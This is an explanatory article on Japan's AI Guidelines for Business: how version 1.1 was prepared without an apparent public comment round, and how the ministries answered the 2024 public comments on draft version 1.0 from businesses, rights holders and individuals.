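# Public comments on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the making of version 1.1

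## Was version 1.1 put out for public comment?

There is no known record of a public comment round on the draft of version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン). In such a round, a government body invites anyone to send written views on a text before adopting it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issues the guidelines jointly with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). They are non-binding guidance for organisations in Japan that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence in their work. Version 1.1 came out on 28 March 2025. The public comments that the ministries published, along with their replies, date from early 2024 and concern the draft of version 1.0.

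There is also no known official statement that the ministries skipped public comment. But their papers describe the revision in detail without mentioning a comment round, so there probably wasn't one.

### What the guidelines are

The guidelines merged and replaced three older texts: MIC's draft guidelines on AI development (2017), its guidelines on AI utilisation (2019) and METI's governance guidelines (2022). In the main text of version 1.1, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), MIC and METI explain why they chose soft law, meaning voluntary rules with no legal penalty. They write that Japan hopes AI will ease the labour shortage of an ageing society, but that statutes lag behind the technology and detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation. The ministries therefore set goals and let each business decide how to meet them.

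Ignoring the guidelines is not itself illegal, but companies must still follow the laws the guidelines refer to, such as those on copyright and personal information. The ministries warn that a company may lose business opportunities and struggle to maintain its value if society judges its efforts inadequate.

The guidelines address everyone who handles AI in the course of business, public bodies included, and assign tasks to three roles:

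- A developer builds AI systems. It collects data, trains and tests the model, and constructs the system around it.
- A provider builds an AI system into an application, product or service and offers that to others.
- A business user uses such a system or service in its own work, within the limits that the provider intended.

One company may fill several of these roles. The guidelines do not apply to people who use AI outside work or to those who supply data, but they do cover how businesses should treat these users and handle the data they obtain from suppliers.

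The main text sets out aims, ten principles common to all three roles (including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency), and points specific to each role. A longer annex explains how to put them into practice, with case studies, checklists and notes on contracts. Throughout, the ministries recommend a "risk-based approach", in which a business matches the effort it puts into precautions to the size and likelihood of the harm.

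The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, version 1.0 appeared on 19 April 2024, version 1.01 on 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 four months later. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026 and was still the latest edition that July, when Minoda (2026) described it in a law firm's newsletter. Nagano (2025), a METI official, wrote in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that the guidelines are updated once or twice a year, with no fixed frequency.

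### The timetable of version 1.1

The best evidence on how the ministries prepared version 1.1 is a set of slides, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和６年度更新内容* (2025), which they showed to their expert panels in March 2025. The panels are committees of academics, company staff and civil society members that review each draft. The slides list the sources of the revision as the panel members' opinions, a survey of businesses and interviews with them, and research into developments in Japan and abroad, but do not list public comments. The ministries also sorted the changes into seven topics and attributed each to MIC's panels, METI's panel, both, or businesses, and none to the general public.

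The schedule left little time for public comment on a complete draft. MIC's two panels met jointly online on 7 March and received complete drafts of the main text and the annex. According to MIC's minutes, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第30回）AIガバナンス検討会（第26回）合同会議 議事概要* (2025), officials then said that METI's panel would discuss the draft, the ministries would make the necessary changes and consult other ministries, and publication would follow within the month. METI's panel met on 17 March. Its members agreed to leave the final edits to the chairs of the panels, and METI's *第6回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025) gives late March to early April as the expected time of publication. The ministries published version 1.1 on 28 March, 21 days after the first meeting and 11 days after the second.

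Version 1.0 had taken much longer. MIC's *Solicitation for Opinions on (Draft) AI Guidelines for business* (2024) announced that the ministries would compile version 1.0 based on the comments they received. The comment period ran for 31 days, from 20 January to 19 February 2024, according to the ministries' summary of comments and replies, *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024). The panels met on 14 March to discuss the results, and version 1.0 came out on 19 April. In its release that day, MIC (2024) reported 3,947 opinions and linked to the call for comments on e-Gov, the government's online portal. A comment period of the same length on the draft of 7 March 2025 would have ended in April, after version 1.1 was published.

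Neither set of minutes mentions a public comment round among the remaining steps, though there was time for a shorter one, and Japanese government bodies do hold rounds of a single week. The only phrase that could refer to one is METI's remark that publication would follow "government procedures" (政府の手続き). METI probably meant coordination with the ministries concerned, which a senior MIC official had mentioned ten days earlier. An open round on an earlier draft over the winter is even harder to reconcile with the slides, which don't list one among the ministries' sources, although the ministries would have had every reason to include it.

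One document seems to suggest that version 1.1 was put out for public comment. MIC and METI's summary slides for the new edition, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025), describe how the ministries work with outside groups and mention "public comments" as a way of gathering a wide range of opinions. But the relevant slide gives no date or version, and it describes the guidelines as a whole, including the merger of the three older texts in version 1.0. The 2024 comment round is enough to explain the mention.

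The same slide distinguishes public comments from an "opinion inquiry" (意見照会) addressed to about 100 experts, company staff and civic groups. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025) sorts the views from an opinion inquiry held from 15 to 31 October 2025 for the update that became version 1.2. That inquiry may well have gone only to selected people, and its name alone does not show that it was open to the public. In *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the ministries again listed panel members, a business survey and research as their sources for version 1.2. They presented those slides on 12 March 2026 and published version 1.2 19 days later, so the process used in spring 2025 looks like the start of a routine.

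The ministries' reason for consulting the public on version 1.0 but not on version 1.1 can only be inferred. An MIC official told the panels on 7 March that the changes were mainly in the annex and that the basic ideas in the main text stayed largely the same. The ministries may therefore have seen version 1.1 as a routine update to a document whose basic ideas the public had already commented on. That reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because Anderson Mori & Tomotsune found substantive additions, including advice to keep material that infringes copyright out of training data and to respond, within reason, when rights holders ask for information about that data. People outside the panels had a direct interest in the wording of both.

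On 17 March, a member of METI's panel raised a related question for future updates, asking whether the ministries should simply keep publishing a new edition each March or April or make more use of a "multi-stakeholder process".

### When the law requires a comment round

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act requires government bodies to consult the public on certain drafts, normally for at least 30 days. Agencies may also hold voluntary rounds, for which the law sets no minimum length. A user of the social network X, whose note is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), drew this distinction from the e-Gov portal and counted 17 voluntary rounds since the start of 2023. Their median length was 15 days, and eight lasted less than two weeks. The count is anonymous and only a rough guide, but it suggests that short voluntary rounds are common.

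The Act's duty to seek public comment can extend to non-binding texts. It covers cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances, but also the standards an agency sets for its "administrative guidance" (行政指導), the requests without legal force that Japanese ministries make to particular parties. It is unclear whether the AI Guidelines for Business count as such standards. They address every business involved with AI and do not set out how a ministry will treat any particular one, which suggests that the duty does not apply. The ministries did not discuss this in their slides on the revision. If the duty does not apply, they were free to hold a comment round of any length or none, and the 31-day round in 2024 did not oblige them to hold another.

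### Consultations easily mistaken for this one

METI's older governance guidelines, one of the three texts that the AI Guidelines for Business replaced, also had a "version 1.1", dated 28 January 2022, so the two can be confused. The ministries listed the older text under that name in their instructions to commenters for the 2024 round, *意見公募要領*. Any comments on it are not comments on version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business.

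A more likely source of confusion is a public comment round that the Cabinet Office held while the ministries were preparing version 1.1. It concerned the interim report of the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation, and ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) records 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations.

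The report dealt with the choice between legislation and soft law, and some of the comments mentioned the guidelines. Microsoft praised the voluntary guidelines of April 2024. The company AiCAN wanted the report to treat what the guidelines call non-business users as one of the main parties, because they are the people AI systems affect. The Cabinet Office replied that the report kept to the three roles in the AI life cycle but noted that others deserved consideration. MIC and METI listed the work of these two bodies among the developments they had researched, and version 1.1 cites the interim report in a footnote. Comments from this round could therefore have reached the guidelines indirectly, but nobody submitted them as comments on the draft of version 1.1.

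The Cabinet Office consulted the public again at the end of 2025, on a guideline under the AI Promotion Act, the 2025 law on AI research and use. This guideline is easy to mix up with the AI Guidelines for Business because its Japanese name uses a word that also means "guideline" (指針), and it too asks businesses to act voluntarily. The Cabinet Office put out an outline for comment from 21 to 27 November and a full draft from 5 to 11 December. The second round drew 377 comments, 69 from organisations and 308 from individuals, according to the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025).

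Many of the published comments concern the text, but several criticize the timing. The most detailed complaint came from the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation. In its *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), the association supported the voluntary approach but argued that it cannot work without industry's cooperation. The association said one week was too short to learn what industry thought, even in a voluntary comment procedure, and asked for about a month. It also objected that the Cabinet Office had published the results of the November round on the day the December round opened, without making clear how those comments had changed the text.

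Another commenter worried that a one-week comment period over-represents individuals with strong views on their rights, because they can write at once while AI companies must first clear a response internally. The Cabinet Office replied that it had to finish the guideline by the end of the year, and that it had consulted on both the outline and the draft to be as careful as time allowed.

In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy commented on another non-binding text, a draft "principle code" for generative AI that would ask companies to comply with each principle or explain why they do not. The association (2026) pointed out that investors' advisers had begun to consider AI governance when assessing companies. A company that departs from such a code may look dishonest whatever its reasons, and the association feared that this would make the code compulsory in practice.

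## What did businesses ask for in 2024, and how did the ministries answer?

The 2024 round covered the main text and annex of draft version 1.0. The ministries received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. They counted a comment as an individual's unless they could tell that an organisation had sent it, so the second figure may include some comments from businesses. METI's older governance guidelines had drawn only 12 comments in almost ten weeks in 2021, according to METI's *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022).

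Many of the business commenters wanted the guidelines to stay voluntary, and so did the ministries. The two sides disagreed about how demanding and how specific the guidelines should be. The ministries softened quite a few sentences on request, but rarely agreed to define a term or set a threshold.

### Who took part

The ministries listed the 47 organisations without sorting them by type, so the grouping below is approximate.

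| Group | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Companies outside the media (17) | BIPROGY, Chowa Giken, Fujitsu, Google, InterTech Research, LocationMind, LY Corporation, Microsoft Japan, Mitsubishi Electric, MOTEX, SAS Institute Japan, SoftBank, Speecom, Stripe Japan, Tanabata Institute, Workday, Zeal |
| Business and industry associations (11) | AI Governance Association, Asia Internet Coalition Japan, BSA, Financial Data Utilizing Association, Japan Association of New Economy, Japan Deep Learning Association, Japan Digital Health Alliance, Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), Japan Intellectual Property Association, Keidanren, US Chamber of Commerce |
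| Media, publishing and the arts (14) | CBC Television, Chubu-Nippon Broadcasting, Shinchosha, Universal Music, WOWOW, the associations of commercial broadcasters, record companies, magazine publishers and digital publishers, a federation for artists' copyright, the anime and film association NAFCA, a film copyright association, a creators' group, a group of anti-piracy lawyers |
| Others (5) | Osaka federation of the Buraku Liberation League, an association of consumer advisers, Prototype Policy Institute, Resonate law firm, a student group |

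Keidanren is Japan's largest business federation. BSA is a lobby group for software companies. Its members include Microsoft and Workday, which also submitted their own comments.

### How the ministries replied

The ministries published their answers in the reply document, a set of 109 slides. The first part covers comments on the content of the guidelines, in the order of the guidelines. The second covers other frequent topics, such as calls for regulation (largely about copyright) and the promotion of AI. Each row summarises similar comments, lists the organisations that made them and usually gives a single reply.

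Many rows combine several requests and several names, so it can be impossible to tell who asked for what. Two public submissions dated 19 February, the Japan Association of New Economy's *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対する意見書* (2024) and BSA's English comments (2024), help show what those two groups requested.

The ministries' most common answer by far was a stock reply that they would take note of the opinion and refer to it when considering future updates. This put the request off without promising anything. In other cases they changed the text, explained that it already covered the point, or left the text as it was and gave a reason.

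The panels took up the comments, the replies and the new draft at a single joint meeting only 24 days after the round closed, according to *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業 (AIガバナンスのルールに関する調査研究及び検討会運営)* (2024), a report by METI's contractor, Boston Consulting Group.

In slides from that month, the ministries estimated that about 60% of the comments concerned copyright, about 20% asked for clearer or fuller text, and about 20% dealt with general AI policy or other matters. They said they would mostly answer the requests for clearer or fuller text by amending the guidelines. Judging by the reply document, they made changes much more often when a comment concerned an error or a short phrase than when it asked them to spell out what a company must do.

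### Legal status and the fear of over-regulation

In 2019 Keidanren's AI task force had already warned MIC that its planned guidelines on AI utilisation could discourage companies from using AI, even though they imposed no regulation. A sharper version of this concern appears in the 2024 reply document, in a row that names Google, JEITA, two other associations and individuals. The comment said that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as binding in practice, while foreign companies see no duty to follow them, so the two would not compete on equal terms. It asked the ministries to state that businesses need only take the steps they consider necessary once they have identified the risks, and the ministries gave their standard reply.

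The ministries were more willing to change individual sentences. The draft stated that businesses had a responsibility to use AI to improve human society. Commenters called this excessive, so the ministries removed the word "responsibility" and instead asked businesses to be conscious of using AI for that purpose. The ministries did not address an accompanying request to replace "should" with milder wording such as "is expected to".

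JEITA and Keidanren objected to a sentence that treated local laws and stakeholders' expectations the same way. They argued that businesses must obey the law but should each decide how to respond to expectations. The ministries accepted this and changed the wording to say that a business should comply with local laws and "is expected" to respond to stakeholders' wishes. After comments from Google, JEITA and Keidanren, the ministries also limited two tasks for business users, providing information and running a contact point for enquiries, to what is reasonable.

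The Japan Association of New Economy was more guarded than most. It passed on member companies' points but reserved its final opinion, saying that the ministries still had to consider whether the guidelines would encourage the use of AI or obstruct industry. It also asked them to explain what a company gains by following the guidelines, and got the stock reply. A commenter had asked METI the same question in 2021, warning that without an explanation nobody might consult the text. METI replied that AI governance is important for keeping risks acceptable while getting the most out of AI.

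The ministries kept a sentence in the draft that asked businesses to consider involving human judgement, so that AI would not produce unfair results on its own. The association had pointed out that companies routinely let AI sort audiences for advertising, which need not be unfair, and proposed limiting the advice to cases where fairness is in doubt. The ministries answered that businesses could already adapt each measure to their system, its purpose and their resources. JEITA, Keidanren, Microsoft Japan and SAS raised similar points, and in reply the ministries added that businesses do need to consider whether a person should be involved.

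### Overlap with existing law

The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the draft mixed voluntary suggestions with existing legal requirements, and asked the ministries to separate them. Separating them would have made the guidelines easier to use, because a company that mistakes a legal duty for a suggestion risks breaking the law. The reply document does not answer this request directly. The closest reply is to Mitsubishi Electric, which had asked why the common principles did not include obeying the law. The ministries said they place legal compliance above the principles, as something every business must do.

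Some commenters also objected that the guidelines strayed into matters for government. Google, LY Corporation, the Asia Internet Coalition Japan and the US Chamber of Commerce are among those listed next to comments that competition law already covers fair competition, and that education and innovation are primarily the state's responsibility. The ministries kept all three topics, describing them as areas where they expect businesses to work with the rest of society as well as act individually.

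The Asia Internet Coalition Japan also asked how the guidelines would relate to a basic law on AI that a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had recently proposed. The ministries put off answering that question too.

### The boundaries between the three roles

Google, the AI Governance Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and several others are listed as commenting that international discussions, unlike the Japanese scheme, distinguish between developers, deployers and users. A "deployer" puts an AI system into use, and some deployers count as business users under the Japanese scheme. The commenters feared that a classification used only in Japan would cause needless confusion. They asked the ministries to revisit it at a suitable time, and the ministries gave their stock reply.

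BSA welcomed the three roles as simpler than those in an earlier outline, but wanted examples of who belongs in each. Its main concern was AI that customers can adapt. A software company may sell a general, low-risk tool, and the customer then chooses the data, the settings and what to do with the results. BSA wanted the section for business users to cover such tools, because the customer knows most about how the system works in practice. The reply document has no entry on this.

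BSA read the draft's rules for advanced AI as requiring a developer to find and fix risks even after another organisation had taken over the system. It asked the ministries to assign each duty to whoever has the information and control to carry it out. The ministries listed the request but postponed it.

The ministries gave better answers to narrower questions. After SAS and individuals asked about sales agents, the ministries added a note to the annex that an agent may be a provider, with duties that depend on its work. Mitsubishi Electric pointed out that a provider often cannot monitor a system after delivery, because the customer may keep its use of the system secret. The ministries rewrote the passage so that providers respond when they learn of a violation.

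The ministries turned down a request from Google to move the choice of a pre-trained model from the developer's tasks to the provider's. They noted that any of the three roles may train an existing model further, which a footnote already mentioned.

### The burden on small firms

The Japan Association of New Economy made the most detailed argument about the burden of the guidelines. It picked out three of the developer's tasks: making a system verifiable, explaining to providers how the developer has followed the common principles, and documenting development. Each creates paperwork, which the association feared would slow start-ups with few staff. It proposed varying the level of self-regulation by the type of model, how much of the development the company does itself, and how seriously the product could affect people's lives or property.

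The ministries replied that they could not spell out in general terms what a business should do, because it depends on the business's model and service. This was why the text already used phrases such as "within a reasonable range". Such phrases protect small firms from demands they cannot meet, but also leave them to work out what is reasonable. The association had asked for help with this, and small firms are the least likely to have lawyers who can do it.

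The ministries made a partial concession to a comment listed under the names of Chowa Giken and the Japan Deep Learning Association. The comment said the draft seemed to require as much documentation as possible regardless of risk, which would put Japanese AI companies behind foreign rivals in speed and investment. It asked for permission to choose which records to keep according to risk. The ministries added a note that any suitable tool will do and that records need not be on paper or follow a set format, which makes record-keeping easier but does not reduce the number of records.

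The Deep Learning Association also thought fail-safe functions were too demanding for small developers and suggested listing simpler measures, such as warnings or shutting the system down. The ministries postponed this change.

The Japan Association of New Economy also proposed a certification scheme so that companies could officially state that they follow the guidelines. The ministries' summary included the accompanying request for more detail on privacy and security but left out the certification proposal.

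### Fit with foreign rules

In its English outline of version 1.0, MIC promised to align the guidelines closely with principles and regulatory trends abroad. Businesses pressed for this in specific places, starting with the definition of AI. The draft described an AI system as one containing software that can operate and learn with varying degrees of autonomy. BSA recommended the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. That definition centres on a machine inferring from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Seven other organisations, including Microsoft Japan and JEITA, are listed in the same row. The ministries postponed the matter. Answering a separate comment, they explained that the draft also quoted a Japanese industrial standard based on an international one.

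A second dispute was over the term "advanced AI systems". The draft took its rules for these systems from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. BSA wanted the term to cover only the most capable models that pose a high risk of harm. The ministries answered that they were quoting the Hiroshima Process and had kept the term broad enough to cover generative AI and future advanced systems. But they accepted Google's point that some of the rules apply only to developers of advanced systems.

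The AI Governance Association, Mitsubishi Electric and individuals are listed beside several objections to the wording of these rules. One objection was that "comply" (遵守) sounds legally binding, whereas the Hiroshima text only calls for commitment. The ministries kept the word because they were quoting the Japanese translation of the Hiroshima documents.

BSA also asked for a clear distinction between high-risk and low-risk uses. It proposed classing AI as high-risk when it decides whether someone qualifies for housing, a job, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, and advising organisations to assess the impact of such systems and publicly confirm that they had done so. The ministries postponed this. The Japan Association of New Economy and the AI Governance Association asked what level of risk the advice on profiling assumed. The ministries replied that they would not specify one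 because it depends on the model and the service.

Others, including Microsoft Japan and the US Chamber of Commerce, asked how the guidelines matched foreign frameworks, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The ministries pointed to the annex's list of foreign guidelines and otherwise gave the stock reply.

### Disclosure to customers and other firms

The draft asked businesses to tell stakeholders how they had collected and labelled data, how they had trained and tested a model, and which model they had built on. The Japan Association of New Economy objected that this information is often the core of a product's value. The draft allowed for trade secrets and for what society would consider reasonable, but the association said companies could hardly judge how much to reveal. It asked for sample entries, which the ministries postponed.

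The ministries answered some concerns by explaining what the guidelines did not require. The US Chamber of Commerce worried that businesses would have to provide information in real time, and the ministries replied that the text did not require this. BSA supported documenting where data comes from but opposed unconditional publication of those records. The ministries replied that the guidelines did not require that either. JEITA and Keidanren asked the ministries to make clear that the listed items of information were examples, and the ministries agreed.

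Keidanren asked why business users and providers should have to share information with the companies that supply them. The ministries added text to explain that those who receive explanations should say which ones they need, so that the supplier can prepare them.

The ministries' replies on how long to keep records are hard to reconcile. Google, citing privacy, asked for the words "a reasonable period" in several places and got the stock reply. Another row lists the Asia Internet Coalition Japan alongside record companies, who wanted information about training material kept long enough for rights holders to use it. In that case the ministries amended the text to say that businesses would consider how useful logs are for investigating accidents or proving liability when deciding how long to keep them, and would keep other documents for "a certain period".

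Outside audits, which the draft suggested as one way to check a company's AI management, raised a similar problem of confidentiality. BSA wanted the suggestion removed, arguing that there were too few agreed standards to audit against and that publishing the results would discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. It had given a similar warning in its October 2023 comments on the earlier outline. Workday also asked the ministries to drop outside audits and recommend impact assessments instead. The ministries deferred both requests.

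### From a submission to the text of version 1.0

The last item in the Japan Association of New Economy's submission concerns page 128 of the draft annex, where the advice to business users begins. The association noted that the guidelines address everyone who uses AI in business, and so asked whether this part should also cover people improperly entering confidential information into AI systems, given the danger of leaks.

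In the reply document the ministries placed this under the heading "inappropriate input", with the association as the only named commenter. They agreed to add a line on security to Part 5 of the main text, which covers business users, saying that these users should take care not to enter confidential or similar information improperly into AI systems and services. The association had asked about the annex, so the ministries gave its point a more prominent place than it had requested. They also noted that the annex already listed leaks of confidential information among the risks of AI.

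In the same row, the association also asked for the guidelines to give examples of what developers should disclose, such as whether they train on what users type in and whether users can opt out. The ministries did not answer this request. The new line makes business users responsible for what they enter, but does not help them find out what happens to it afterwards.

Google asked the ministries to delete "confidential information" (機密情報) from Part 2 because the term has no proper legal definition. The ministries agreed to revise that passage, without giving the new wording, but then used the same term in Part 5.

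### Consultation on later versions

The Japan Association of New Economy also asked the ministries to hear from a wide range of affected businesses before each update. The reply document puts this request in the same row as a call to disclose how the ministries had worked with outside groups on the draft. That row also names the AI Governance Association, the Asia Internet Coalition Japan and Stripe Japan, among others. A separate row contains requests for a timetable of updates and an explanation of how the ministries would collect and use opinions. The ministries gave the stock reply to both rows, so they began the next revision without having promised businesses another chance to comment.

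## What did rights holders, civil society groups and individuals ask for in 2024?

Commenters outside the technology industry mostly wanted firmer rules than businesses did, especially on training AI with copyrighted works. The ministries improved some sentences at their request, but left copyright to the Agency for Cultural Affairs and made no commitments on penalties, compulsory labels or binding law.

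The media and arts commenters included the publisher Shinchosha, associations of magazine and digital publishers, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association, the Recording Industry Association of Japan and the anime and film association NAFCA. A creators' group and a group of anti-piracy lawyers also commented. Few civil society groups did. The main ones were an association of consumer advisers and the Osaka federation of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards descendants of Japan's former outcaste communities.

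### What individuals wrote about

Copyright was the subject of 60% of the comments. Organisations sent too few comments to account for much of that share, so roughly half or more of the individuals' comments must have been about copyright. According to the ministries' slides of March 2024, many people worried that developers train AI on creators' work without permission, and that AI then closely imitates a real artist's style. Others thought current copyright law suited AI development and wanted to keep it.

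Some individuals opposed generative AI outright, and one called it a product of "exploitation and plagiarism". Others feared unemployment, heavy use of water and electricity, or a decline in Japanese illustration and manga. Several wanted the arts treated separately. They welcomed AI for programming or for deciphering old manuscripts, but not for making pictures, music or fiction.

Supporters of AI also submitted comments. One argued that AI would help aspiring manga artists who cannot hire assistants. Another wanted the government to tell the public that generative AI is not illegal, and the ministries replied that they would consider ways to promote the guidelines.

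Most of these general comments appear in the second part of the reply document. Besides pointing to a footnote on copyright, the ministries agreed to only one amendment there, in response to an individual who said that official Japanese style required a different word for "or".

Individuals had more success getting the draft changed when they commented on a particular sentence. One objected to the draft's description of generative AI as producing "entirely new" images and text, and the ministries deleted those words.

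### Training on copyrighted works

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets people use a work without permission if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses nor to let others enjoy them. Training an AI model can fall under this exception, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. MIC and METI left the interpretation of the article to the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is in charge of copyright policy, and referred to its work in a footnote.

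The Agency was holding its own consultation on AI and copyright during the 2024 round. It received nearly 25,000 comments, according to National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024). That was more than six times as many as MIC and METI received.

In *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に関する意見* (2024), its submission to the Agency, the Recording Industry Association argued that lawmakers had created the exception for uses with little effect on the market for a work. It said lawmakers had not foreseen that AI would learn from existing works and then quickly produce competing ones in large numbers. It therefore asked the Agency to interpret the article so that rights holders would not suffer unexpected harm.

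Many commenters nevertheless asked MIC and METI to act on training themselves. A row in the reply document that names the creators' group, a federation for artists' copyright, the company Speecom and individuals contains these requests:

- a ban on training without permission
- licences or payment for the works used
- a right for creators to opt out
- action against training on illegal data, such as child sexual abuse images
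- clear information about the sources of training data

The ministries replied that the guidelines already assume compliance with the law, which covers the ban on illegal data, and that the annex deals with tracing the origin of data. They did not address payment or opting out. Their answer is adequate for plainly illegal material but not for unlicensed training in general, because the commenters were objecting to what the law allows.

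The same problem arises with pirated works. The anti-piracy lawyers, the creators' group and the two publishers' associations appear beside comments on this subject. One comment put the damage from manga piracy sites at about ¥381.8 billion in 2023. In another, the commenter argued that such sites are easy to recognise, because they carry exact copies of popular titles and mostly pornographic advertising. The commenter wanted the law to treat training on their contents as infringement if the developer knew, or had good reason to know, that the copies were pirated, or at least wanted the guidelines to tell businesses not to do this. The ministries gave their stock reply.

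The ministries had good reasons to leave interpreting copyright law to the Agency, since voluntary guidance cannot change what the Copyright Act permits and a second official interpretation could have confused companies. SoftBank, Zeal and the Asia Internet Coalition Japan are listed beside a request to keep the guidelines consistent with the Agency's work. The ministries responded to that request with the footnote. But they could also have advised businesses to avoid pirated material, as they did a year later in version 1.1.

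The ministries did revise one passage, which had stated that businesses could obtain data from public sources such as the internet. A commenter wanted it to add that anyone collecting works for "enjoyment" needs permission, and pointed out that the draft encouraged businesses to "enjoy" the greatest possible benefit from AI. The argument is weak, since Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act concerns enjoying a work, not profiting from an AI system. Still, the ministries reworded the passage to say that those who obtain data are responsible for how they handle it. They also promised to keep considering whether the guidelines should cover data suppliers.

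Some creators protect their pictures by altering them in ways that disrupt AI training, for example with a tool called Nightshade. Individuals asked the ministries to forbid removing this protection, and the ministries gave their standard reply.

The Commercial Broadcasters Association (2026) repeated the point two years later in its comments on the draft "principle code" for generative AI. It said developers must not train on copyrighted works without permission if people may use the output for enjoyment.

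### Disclosure of training data

Rights holders have little chance of proving infringement if they cannot find out what a developer trained on. The Recording Industry Association and Universal Music are named beside a request that developers be required to log each work they use and share the logs with those affected. The ministries amended the annex, but the new wording covers only the timing of logs, how long to keep them and how to store them, and does not mention individual works. The association had more success with its request about how long to keep records.

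The Recording Industry Association also wanted the guidelines to state that "relevant stakeholders" include rights holders whose rights an AI service has infringed. It asked that these rights holders have a contact point and receive information promptly. The ministries answered that the annex already recommends a contact point for AI incidents, and that the main text tells businesses to give stakeholders a chance to raise problems. They did not say whether rights holders count as stakeholders.

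CBC Television and Chubu-Nippon Broadcasting are among the names listed beside comments on transparency. One comment said that tracing the source of data is important for protecting rights holders, because AI may produce close copies of the works it has learned from. Another said developers should, as a rule, publish what data they had collected and how. It objected to the draft's phrase "technically possible", arguing that a system has no transparency if disclosure is technically impossible. The ministries kept the phrase, saying that the information a business can and should provide depends on its model and service.

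The Commercial Broadcasters Association feared that developers would train AI without limit on programmes, which contain people's likenesses, personal information and criminal histories. It asked that the guidelines make AI businesses responsible for explaining themselves and putting matters right when they harm stakeholders' interests. The ministries grouped this comment with BIPROGY's questions about the meaning of "legal responsibility" and "person responsible", and their reply explained only those two terms.

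### Labels on AI output

The draft followed the Hiroshima Process in recommending watermarks or similar tools, where technically feasible, so that people can identify AI-generated content. Individuals wanted these tools to be compulsory. The creators' group and individuals are also listed as requesting labels on anything made with AI. The ministries gave both requests their standard reply.

Rights holders did not all agree on labelling. CBC Television and Chubu-Nippon Broadcasting are listed beside a request for effective ways to identify AI-generated content and trace who made it, while respecting freedom of expression. The film copyright association accepted that stricter labelling might be justified where AI deceives consumers, but wanted entertainment and artistic expression exempted. The ministries repeated that the right amount of information depends on the model and the service.

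Voluntary guidelines could not have made labels compulsory. The ministries could have made the advice firmer by dropping the words "where technically feasible", but they were reluctant to depart from the Hiroshima text.

### Imitation of voices and likenesses

The draft said that AI must not harm people's lives, bodies or property. One individual wanted "property" to include the voice itself, because people were already selling recordings of others' voices without permission. The commenter argued that protecting only longer readings or songs would not be enough now that synthetic voices are easy to make.

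The ministries referred this to the government's study group on intellectual property in the age of AI, which was considering whether intellectual property rights cover voices. The group published its interim report, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会 中間とりまとめ*, in May 2024, a month after version 1.0 came out. The group stressed that the report had no legal force and gave only its own view at the time, so the referral did not produce a rule that voice actors could rely on.

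The music industry had raised the same concern while the 2024 round was open. That January, nine organisations, including the Recording Industry Association, formed the council AIに関する音楽団体協議会 (2024) and complained that artists had no quick and effective remedy against deepfakes of their voices and likenesses.

Other individuals described harm that had already happened. One knew of several creators who had given up their work after AI users impersonated, defamed or threatened them, and asked what the government would do about it. Shinchosha and NAFCA are among the names listed with a comment calling for protection of the rights and skills of illustrators, actors and voice actors. Both comments got the standard reply. Another individual, who saw a contradiction between the guidelines' respect for human dignity and how easily anyone could copy a creator's style, got no better a response.

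### False information

The Commercial Broadcasters Association called deepfakes of news and other programmes a threat to the public's right to know and to democracy. It wanted AI businesses to take technical measures to prevent them. The ministries replied that MIC was already studying how to keep online information sound. They also added a note on this to the main text.

On 30 May, the association presented *民間放送から見たデジタル空間の情報流通に関する課題* (2024) to the MIC panel doing that work. The presentation focused on online advertising, including investment scams that use celebrities' names and photographs without permission.

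Individuals raised issues that the draft did not cover. One warned that criminals could wear false fingers so that genuine footage of them would look AI-generated, leaving victims unable to prove what had happened. Another complained that the guidelines contained no clear measures against false information. The ministries postponed both issues.

### Discrimination

The Buraku Liberation League's Osaka federation supported the guidelines' basic philosophy but wanted stronger protection. It feared that people would use AI to spread material inciting discrimination, and asked for rules and sanctions against this. It also worried about recruitment because some companies were using AI to select staff, and nobody outside knew what the systems had learned about Buraku people. The federation wanted a way to demand information and explanations from the businesses concerned, and relief for victims.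 The ministries gave the stock reply to all of these points.

Resonate, a law firm, questioned the draft's suggestion to involve the people concerned in order to avoid bias. It argued that in a society where prejudice is widespread, those people may share it and make the result worse. The ministries gave their stock reply to this too. The firm also proposed letting outsiders check for unexpected bias, for instance by requiring businesses to publish regular reviews. The ministries pointed to a passage advising providers to consider bias in their systems and data, which does not address the request for outside checks.

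An individual had more success with a narrower comment that the draft's wording on hidden and unconscious bias was too limited. The ministries added a footnote to the annex listing three categories from NIST: bias in existing rules and customs, statistical bias, and bias in human perception and habits. The first category covers the kind of prejudice that concerned the Buraku Liberation League, but the footnote doesn't give anyone a right to information.

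Another individual wanted the constitution and international human rights law placed above the guidelines' philosophy. The ministries said the text already treated respect for those rights as the foundation of everything else.

### Consumers and workers

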